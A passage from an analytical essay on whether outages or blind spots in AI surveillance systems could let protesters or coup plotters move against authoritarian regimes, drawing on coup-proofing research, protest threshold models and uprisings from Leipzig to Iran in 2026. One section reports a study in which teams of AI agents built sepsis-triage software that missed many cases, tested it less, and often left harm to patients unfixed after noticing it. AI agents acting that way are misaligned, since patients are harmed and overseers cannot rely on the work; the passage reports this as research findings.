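How much shirking offsets the benefit of extra guards depends on how quickly each guard's effectiveness falls. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, instead assumes that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force then peaks at about 92% with five guards and never falls to zero. Bunn adds that a larger force may be braver, and can require two people to be present for any critical task, which makes it harder for one traitor to do much damage.

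Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* partly supports Sagan. Adding guards improved security at first but then reduced it, because more guards meant more infiltrators. Shirking made this worse, while overconfidence alone didn't make the policy backfire. The result depends on the assumption that the site hires guards without increasing its capacity to supervise them. A ministry that added models and paid people to test them could avoid much of the problem.

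Unlike ordinary machines, AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks themselves, can recognize that they are part of a team, so they could leave work to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The agents had to build software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but the data made it impossible to do both.

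With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and between 1 and 5 for the remaining two. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the models, but it shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to correct it.

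Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, let it change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. This suggests that a ministry shouldn't count on one copy of a model to review another's work unless it makes one of them clearly responsible for the result.

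The experiment tests redundancy only indirectly, because the agents divided one job between them instead of each doing all of it. It used only Claude models, and the effect varied a lot by task. When the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the Mythos Preview team did only 3 points worse than the single agent. If two models classify the same post without knowing about each other, neither can leave the work to the other. The risk is greater for teams of agents that investigate people or run a command centre.

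### Agencies that watch each other

A ruler who fears a coup has a reason to reject that remedy, because a single security body with access to everything could use that access against him. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, Iraq's only security chief, came close to seizing power despite poor organisation and little political support. Iraq then created several agencies with overlapping duties. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) found the same approach in Syria and Saudi Arabia. In all three countries, the agencies watched the army and one another, and had separate lines of communication to the leadership. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970 and none in the following three decades, by which time it had at least nine security and intelligence bodies.

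Some rulers have paid for redundancy on a large scale. Iraq and Saudi Arabia used oil money. Syria, which had less of it, also rewarded its security officials with the profits of corruption and smuggling. Relying on a single AI platform gives rulers a similar reason to pay, since its administrator could hide a conspiracy from the leader or mark his allies as traitors. A cautious dictator might give the army, the police and his own guard separate systems even if no engineer recommended it.

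This is a good objection to the fourth premise, but rival agencies make poor technical backups for each other. Rulers who fear coups often restrict information-sharing and communication between agencies, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Coup-proofing Strategies in Turkey and Egypt*. If the police system stopped, military intelligence could continue its own work, but it would lack the police's files and have little practice using them. The agencies might also have bought the same base model without knowing it.

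Fragmentation also makes the apparatus less effective. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), Sheena Greitens argues, mainly from the cases of Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea, that rulers must choose which threat to prepare for. Agencies that compete and recruit from favoured groups help prevent coups, but they collect poorer intelligence about the population and so tend to use more indiscriminate violence. Pei describes a compromise in China, where several bodies share surveillance work and the party coordinates them. In principle, this arrangement would let a regime use more than one AI system without completely separating its files.

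Creating a rival force is itself dangerous. Erica De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* finds that balancing the army with other security forces makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but not less frequent, and that the odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new force. Her later book adds that rival forces make a coup attempt more likely to become a civil war, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021). A ruler could therefore reasonably fear a rival agency more than the technical failure it is meant to guard against.

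De Bruin also found that rival forces defeat coups mainly because some soldiers have a reason to resist, rather than because plotters struggle to coordinate. AI might weaken that protection. If two agencies' systems both obey anyone with the right password, a plotter who obtains both passwords won't face the resistance that rival officers would offer. To keep the protection, a ruler would have to leave real power with people in each agency.

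### The case that AI makes institutions more durable

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that AI able to do everything people can do would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years or longer. Human institutions shift because their members die, change their minds and misunderstand their predecessors. A digital institution could keep exact copies of its goals and of the AI systems that serve them. If one system started to drift from those goals, the others could restore it from an earlier copy.

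A regime could certainly keep a police model's weights intact by copying them, just as it could any other file. If three copies each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of getting any particular digit wrong, a majority vote gets it wrong only about three times in a trillion. Better methods protect data at lower cost, and regularly comparing the copies stops errors from accumulating.

It would also preserve the model's blind spots exactly. Error correction needs a record of the right answer. An intact copy provides that for a damaged file, but no copy of the model contains the right meaning of Lin's phrase. The durability argument is therefore strong for lost data and gradual drift but weak for mistakes already in the original model.

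But it doesn't rely only on copying. AI as capable as Finnveden and his co-authors assume could investigate odd cases, invent new tests and train different models to check one another. It could also do the work of the 10,000 reviewers, which would make the most expensive kind of spare cheap. The case for correlated failure is strongest during a transition, when a regime has already dismissed the people who could do the work but its AI can't yet find its own mistakes. This period could be short because AI is improving quickly, but a regime could extend it by keeping an old model on its police servers.

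### What a regime is likely to buy

Almost any government can afford backup copies, a few shared sites and a second model for text. Large numbers of trained people and a second large model for video are expensive. A shortage of money isn't the main reason to expect too little redundancy in China, although it may be in a poor county.

Officials also have to want the right kind of redundancy, and they have more reason to pay for a second site than for a second model. A second site guards against outages, which embarrass officials within minutes, as one did the data chief in Xi'an. A second model could reveal blind spots, but nobody blames officials for those that nobody has found, and looking for them can only make their figures worse. The Cyberspace Administration of China wants departments to monitor response times and accuracy in real time. Any engineer can measure response times, but measuring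 accuracy on a new kind of protest requires someone to know the right answer. A department that pays for a second model must also justify it under guidelines that suggest cross-checking but warn against duplicate construction.

A dictator may refuse some of the most useful protections even if he has the money for them. Officers who can overrule the model might also disobey the ruler. Agencies that can read each other's files could conspire. Reviewers can find a blind spot only by reading posts that the censors want to keep hidden, and a serious drill produces a written account of how to disable the police.

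The fourth premise is therefore weak for outages, at least where officials have learned from a fire elsewhere, but much stronger for blind spots. A second model would find some blind spots cheaply. Finding those that both models share requires independent people who are free to report bad news, and an authoritarian government has political reasons to keep few of them.

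## How long an outage must last before people can mobilize

The argument's fifth premise is that an interruption could last long enough for opponents to act. If they need a month to organise, a regime that restores its surveillance within a week has lost little, so a spare system doesn't have to take over instantly. Upheavals since 1989 suggest that a mass movement usually takes days or weeks to grow, which is longer than most outages last. But once a movement was under way, governments have often lost control within about a day.

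### How a protest grows

Many people who dislike a government will protest only if enough others do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the proportion of a group they would have to see join a riot before joining too. People have thresholds partly because the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

The thirty police units that might refuse to fire on a crowd had thresholds of this kind. In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people in a square will riot once a certain number of others have. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, so all of them end up rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot stops after one person breaks a window.

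Less contrived crowds can be just as sensitive. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 people. By Granovetter's equation, raising the standard deviation from 12.2 to 12.3 increases the riot from five or six people to everyone.

Nobody, including the secret police, can see people's thresholds in advance. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argued that people hide their dislike of a government while the opposition looks weak, which he called preference falsification. If the opposition then appears to grow even slightly, support for a government that looked solid can collapse. Hidden thresholds explain why revolutions come as a surprise, but they also make the theory hard to test, because some set of thresholds will fit almost any outcome.

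Surveillance makes punishment more likely, so people need a larger crowd before they will join a protest. Suppose 12 people will protest whatever happens. With the cameras off, the crowd doubles each round, reaching 192 people after four rounds and 3,072 after eight. With the cameras on, each person needs a crowd slightly more than twice as large before joining, so the 12 attract nobody. If the cameras come back after four rounds, the crowd starts to shrink. If they come back after eight, there may be more protesters than the local police can arrest, and the cameras would then deter few people.

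How long people take to mobilize depends on how soon they see what others have done. Eight rounds take eight hours if people check their phones every hour and can walk to the square, eight days if they gather each evening after work, and eight weeks if they meet once a week.

The 1989 Leipzig protests grew out of Monday prayers for peace at St Nicholas' Church, where about 1,200 people gathered on 4 September, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) recounts that people demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September, and that turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November. Growing from 1,200 to 300,000 in nine weeks means doubling about every eight days. East Germany had seen no mass demonstrations since 1953, when the state violently suppressed a revolt by 500,000 people.

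Lohmann's earlier article, *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, interprets the turnout at each Leipzig march as showing people something about the regime that others had known but kept to themselves. In a related working paper, *Rationality, Revolution, and Revolt*, she argues that a protest's influence depends on how far turnout exceeds expectations and on whether moderates take part. An outage could therefore make a protest less persuasive. If everybody knew the cameras were off, a crowd of 5,000 would be less surprising and would reveal less about how angry people were.

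Whether people revolt can depend as much on what they expect from each other as on their grievances. In a model in the 1997 article, ten people each decide whether to revolt, and the regime falls if at least three do. Each person weighs the private loss from taking part against the chance of making the difference. The model has three stable outcomes. In one, nobody takes part. In another, each person takes part with a probability of 3.6%, and the revolt has about a 0.5% chance of success. In the third, the probability is 28% and the revolt succeeds 57% of the time. The people are the same in all three cases, and only their expectations differ. So news of an outage might move a population from one outcome to another, but only if people hear it and know that others have heard it too.

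### What has to happen before the repair

To exploit an outage, people have to notice it, learn that others have noticed, and gather in large numbers before engineers repair the system or human staff take over its work.

Noticing the outage can be the slowest part of mobilizing. Millions of people knew within minutes that Xi'an's health code had crashed, because they couldn't get into shops or stations. By contrast, if the police lose a model that looks for threats, the cameras Lin sees look the same as before. She might become suspicious when no officer arrives to break up a gathering. But if officers normally come to 70% of small gatherings, they already miss 30%. They would miss five in a row only about once in 400 times, so she might need to hold several gatherings before she could be fairly confident that the model was down.

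Neighbours might each suspect an outage and still stay at home because they don't know that the others suspect it too. A leaked police memo or a report on foreign radio would help more than even widespread private suspicion. If the outage also stopped social media platforms from approving posts, the news would have to travel by word of mouth.

A protest can also benefit from an outage that no protester notices. Chinese police try to prevent protests by visiting people beforehand, and one visit on Thursday might be enough to stop a gathering on Friday. If the police system is down on Thursday, the officers might not be told to go.

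But the system will often catch up. Suppose it can process posts three times as fast as they normally arrive. After an outage of 24 hours, it clears the backlog in another 12, and if it takes the oldest posts first, none waits longer than 24 hours. Such an outage beginning on Thursday evening could hide a call to meet on Friday afternoon, but not a march that people had been planning openly for two weeks.

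A blind spot can give organisers more time than an outage, but Lin wouldn't know that the model was failing to detect her slang phrase. The blind spot would therefore protect gatherings she had already decided to hold, but it wouldn't encourage many cautious people to join.

People have less time to mobilize during an outage if the regime can fall back on human surveillance. Neighbourhood workers and informants could take over part of the monitoring within a day or two, which might be long before engineers restore the system.

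### Cameras that keep recording

Cameras can keep recording while the model that analyses their footage is down, and the police can run the model on the recordings once it is working again. If 200 cameras cover the streets around a three-hour demonstration, and the police check one picture per second from each, they have about 2.2 million pictures to search. A chip that can search 100 pictures a second for faces would finish in six hours.

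Iran's authorities searched for protesters this way after the uprising of January 2026. Ynetnews' *Iran’s crackdown continues* reports that they reviewed footage from street cameras, shops and drones. CircleID's *Iran expands digital dragnet after crushing protests* adds that they used phone location data and facial recognition to compile lists of suspects. Some people received text messages saying the state had recorded their presence at "illegal gatherings", and others lost the use of their SIM cards.

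The New York Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026) reported that facial recognition and location data had sometimes identified the wrong people. Such errors may not reassure potential protesters, who could be arrested for attending or for looking like someone who did. The search was still going on in October, nine months after the uprising, when Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) described it as part of a new era of repression. Chinese police similarly detained some participants after the blank-paper protests of 2022.

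An outage therefore mostly protects people from being stopped on the day. To escape punishment later, they also need the recordings to be missing, for example after a fire in the building that stores them, or they need to wear masks and leave their phones at home. Otherwise they have to rely on the size of the crowd. A human rights organisation estimated that Iran had arrested more than 50,000 people by mid-February. If two million took part, that is about one arrest for every forty participants. Those odds are far better than Lin's group of twelve would get, but only people who join an already huge crowd get them.

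People don't always fear being arrested next month as much as being arrested tonight, and a few bold people may be enough to start a cascade. The stored recordings mainly deter the cautious majority who would have to join later.

### How fast governments have fallen

None of the six upheavals in this table began with a surveillance outage, so while they show how quickly governments can lose control, they don't show how much an outage would help.

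| Upheaval | Began | Turning point | Days between | Fastest decisive stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | 25 September 1989, Leipzig | 9 November, Berlin Wall opened | 45 | One evening, 9 October, when police let some 70,000 people march through Leipzig |
| Romania | 16 December 1989, Timișoara | 22 December, Nicolae Ceaușescu fled | 6 | About 24 hours after a crowd jeered him in Bucharest |
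| Egypt | 25 January 2011 | 11 February, Hosni Mubarak fell | 17 | Less than 18 hours on 28 January, when police lost control of Cairo |
| Bangladesh | 1 July 2024 | 5 August, Sheikh Hasina fled | 35 | About a day and a half, 4–5 August |
| Syria | 27 November 2024 | 8 December, Bashar al-Assad fled | 11 | Three days, from the fall of Hama to the fall of Damascus |
| Nepal | 8 September 2025 | 9 September, K. P. Sharma Oli resigned | 1 | About 30 hours |

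Each case had a different cause. A congregation in Timișoara tried to stop its pastor's eviction, and students in Bangladesh objected to quotas for government jobs. Young Nepalis were angry about corruption and a ban on 26 social media platforms. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 full-time staff in 1989 and was still operating when the Leipzig crowds grew.

Two of the cases are also poor models for a popular uprising against a surveillance state, because Syria's government fell to an armed offensive after thirteen years of civil war and Nepal's was elected. The table includes only governments that fell, so it probably makes success look quicker and easier than it is.

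Half of the upheavals took less than two weeks, but an outage of a few hours at a random moment would still have been a small part of any of them except Nepal's. The final column is more worrying for a regime, because it shows that a single day was often decisive once large crowds were out or an army had started to collapse.

A wave of protests could cause a police platform to fail when the regime most needs it. Surges in traffic helped cause the Xi'an and Microsoft outages, and protests could produce a similar surge. If a platform is down on 1% of days and its failures are random, it has a 1% chance of being down on the regime's worst day. A surge caused by protests could raise that chance to, say, 30%.

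It is less clear how much the outage would hamper the police by then. Facial recognition doesn't disperse a crowd, and Ceaușescu could see the one under his balcony without any software. On such a day, the model would be most useful for helping commanders locate new crowds and decide which streets to close. Losing that help would matter most when protests were spread across a city, as they were in Cairo.

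### Cairo after the phones went dead

Egypt's 2011 communications shutdown was the reverse of a surveillance outage. Mubarak's government cut off the internet and mobile phones in the early hours of 28 January, after three days of protest. Until then, the Cairo protests had stayed in and around Tahrir Square. Hassanpour (2017) found in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* that they spread to every corner of the city that day. By 6 p.m. protesters had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army.

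Hassanpour argues that the blackout made the unrest worse. In a review of an earlier version of the study, Slee (2011) describes eight separate protests in different parts of Cairo and lists three proposed effects of the blackout: it angered people who had been uninterested in politics, made them meet face to face, and broke one large protest into many local ones.

The theory behind this is a threshold model in which people see only their own contacts. Suppose a woman will join a protest if at least a quarter of the people she can see are protesting. Online she follows 100 people, ten of whom are protesting, so she stays at home. When a blackout cuts her off, she can see only her eight neighbours, three of whom are leaving for a march, so she joins them. Someone with many protesters among their online contacts but none on their street would stay at home instead, so a blackout can reduce protest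 in one district while increasing it in another.

The protests on 28 January would probably have grown without the blackout, because it was a Friday and activists had already called for large marches after midday prayers. Slee found the paper valuable but wasn't convinced by its explanation. Clarke and Kocak argue in *Launching Revolution* that Facebook and Twitter helped activists stage the first large protest on 25 January. Their finding and the paper's can both be right, since people need a way to agree on a time and place for the first protest, and by the fourth day nearly everyone in Cairo knew where to go.

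If an AI outage disables only police computers, protesters still have their phones, so they are better placed than Egyptians were on the 28th. If censorship software fails closed and freezes everyone's posts, the regime can't assume that people will stay indoors. But neither failure would have brought down Mubarak without the army, which Hassanpour describes as practically neutral in the days after the 28th.

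### Iran, where the army fired

Iran's government had invested heavily in surveillance by the end of 2025. Leaked company records analysed in Forbidden Stories' *Eyes of Iran* show that the government had secretly acquired FindFace, a powerful Russian facial recognition program. A video from the leak shows the software in use in a Tehran metro station.

On 28 December, shopkeepers and merchants in Tehran began to strike and protest over the economy. Within two days the unrest had spread beyond the markets, according to HRANA's *January 2026 Protests*. Before the government cut communications, the monitoring group Iran Human Rights counted protests in every province and around 120 cities. Surveillance cameras were presumably working during this time, but they did not prevent the protests.

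The blackout of the internet, mobile phones and landlines began at 22:00 on 8 January, according to Iran Human Rights' *New Evidence of Systematic Killings and Violent Suppression*. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) describes a marked escalation in killing soon afterwards, as millions of people took to the streets. Witnesses saw security forces fire rifles and heavy machine guns into crowds. More than 200 injured people reportedly arrived at one Tehran hospital in a single hour.

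Even the lowest estimate of the death toll is large enough to explain why the crowds went home. The government announced 3,117 deaths. A human rights organisation that the UN mission considers credible estimated over 7,000, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the number may have exceeded 30,000.

Soldiers can shoot without a language model, but they need orders, which might travel over a network that an outage could also affect. Iran's security forces, however, deployed across several provinces on a night when the government had cut off ordinary phones, so they must have had other ways to communicate or received their orders beforehand.

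No outage, however long, will bring down a government whose soldiers are willing to keep firing on protesters. Iran and Egypt both cut communications during nationwide uprisings. Within a day, Egypt's police had lost Cairo and its army didn't try to retake it, while Iran's forces killed thousands. The length of the protests doesn't explain the difference, since Iranians had been protesting for twelve days by 8 January, twice as long as Romanians took to overthrow Ceaușescu.

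The punishment then continued for months. In January, plainclothes forces were making mass arrests to deter further protests, Hafezi reported in *Iran rounds up thousands in mass arrest campaign after crushing unrest* (2026). By September the state had executed at least 29 men in connection with the protests, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). In November, Rad's *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* (2026) cited a rights group's count of at least 121 death sentences. The regime also survived the death of its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in US and Israeli airstrikes on 28 February.

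### Hours, days and weeks

The table adds up how long the steps described so far would take for a protest that begins from nothing. It assumes that Lin's group of twelve starts the protest, that the crowd doubles every round, and that 3,000 people are too many for the district's police. The times for noticing the outage and hearing about it from others are guesses.

| Step | Fast | Middling | Slow |
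|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the outage | 1 hour | 1 day | 1 week |
| Learning that others have noticed | 3 hours | 1 day | 1 week |
| Eight rounds of growth | 8 hours | 8 days | 8 weeks |
| Total | 12 hours | 10 days | 10 weeks |

The fast column requires a public failure, working phones and people who are already furious. The slow column resembles Leipzig. A capital city would need a much larger crowd. Growing from 3,000 people to more than 300,000 takes seven more rounds, which raises the fast total to 19 hours and the middling total to 17 days.

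These numbers could easily be several times too high or too low. Crowds don't double at regular intervals, and many would stop growing at a gap in the thresholds, as the riot with one broken window did. The table also doesn't account for the police, who would respond while the crowd was growing.

Under those assumptions, an outage of a few hours is too short to start a mass movement, but it could help people who are already in the street or about to go there. An outage of one to three days could decide whether an uprising that has already begun succeeds, especially if the police are stretched thin across a city. A new movement could probably start only if the outage lasted one to three weeks, people knew about it, and the regime had few humans to take over the AI's work.

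Most of the recorded software outages ended within about a day. Repairs after a disaster can take much longer. After the Daejeon fire, South Korea needed five weeks to restore its top-priority systems. But few regimes would wait that long before falling back on patrols and informants, and these could well prevent slow mobilisation.

The estimate may be too long if people stay less afraid after the repair. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that people who see a surveillance system fail can lose their fear of it. In that case, an outage need only last until people know about it, and the crowd can keep growing after the cameras come back. A regime can try to restore the fear by making examples of people, and Iran's text messages to protesters look like such an attempt.

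### Coups and quiet disobedience

A coup needs far fewer people and much less time, and can succeed or fail within hours. On the morning of 26 July 2023, members of Niger's presidential guard detained the president, and that night officers announced on television that they had removed him. In Turkey, soldiers closed bridges in Istanbul on the evening of 15 July 2016, and by the next morning their coup had largely failed.

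Plotters inside the security services would also learn about an outage sooner than the public because they use the system, and they already know whom to call. The first two steps in the table might take them ten minutes.

Preparation is slower because officers have to sound each other out over weeks or months, and a regime that watches its own officers could detect them during that time. An accidental outage helps them act only if it comes after they are ready. If a plot can stay ready for 30 days, and the platform has a 1% chance of failing each day, independent of other days, the chance of at least one outage in that time is about 26%. Each day of waiting also gives somebody another chance to betray them.

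Plotters could also cause the outage themselves. A shared platform would make this sabotage easier, since they might need one administrator's password instead of thirty. But the outage could warn the ruler, and any guards who stay loyal could close the palace gates without software.

Officials need even less organisation to disobey. A police commander who doesn't want to break up Lin's gathering can say that the alert never arrived, and during an outage his superiors may have no way to check. This helps only commanders who are already reluctant, and large crowds often make them reluctant. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the police held back when faced with some 70,000 people. In Bangladesh, protests had gone on for five weeks before the army reportedly decided, the night before Hasina fled, not to fire on civilians.

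An outage might also make a wider mutiny less likely. In the earlier example of thirty police units, each refusal encouraged other units to refuse because they could see it. If commanders track each other's movements on the shared platform, an outage hides the first refusal, and a unit that would have joined may obey its orders because it thinks no other unit has refused.
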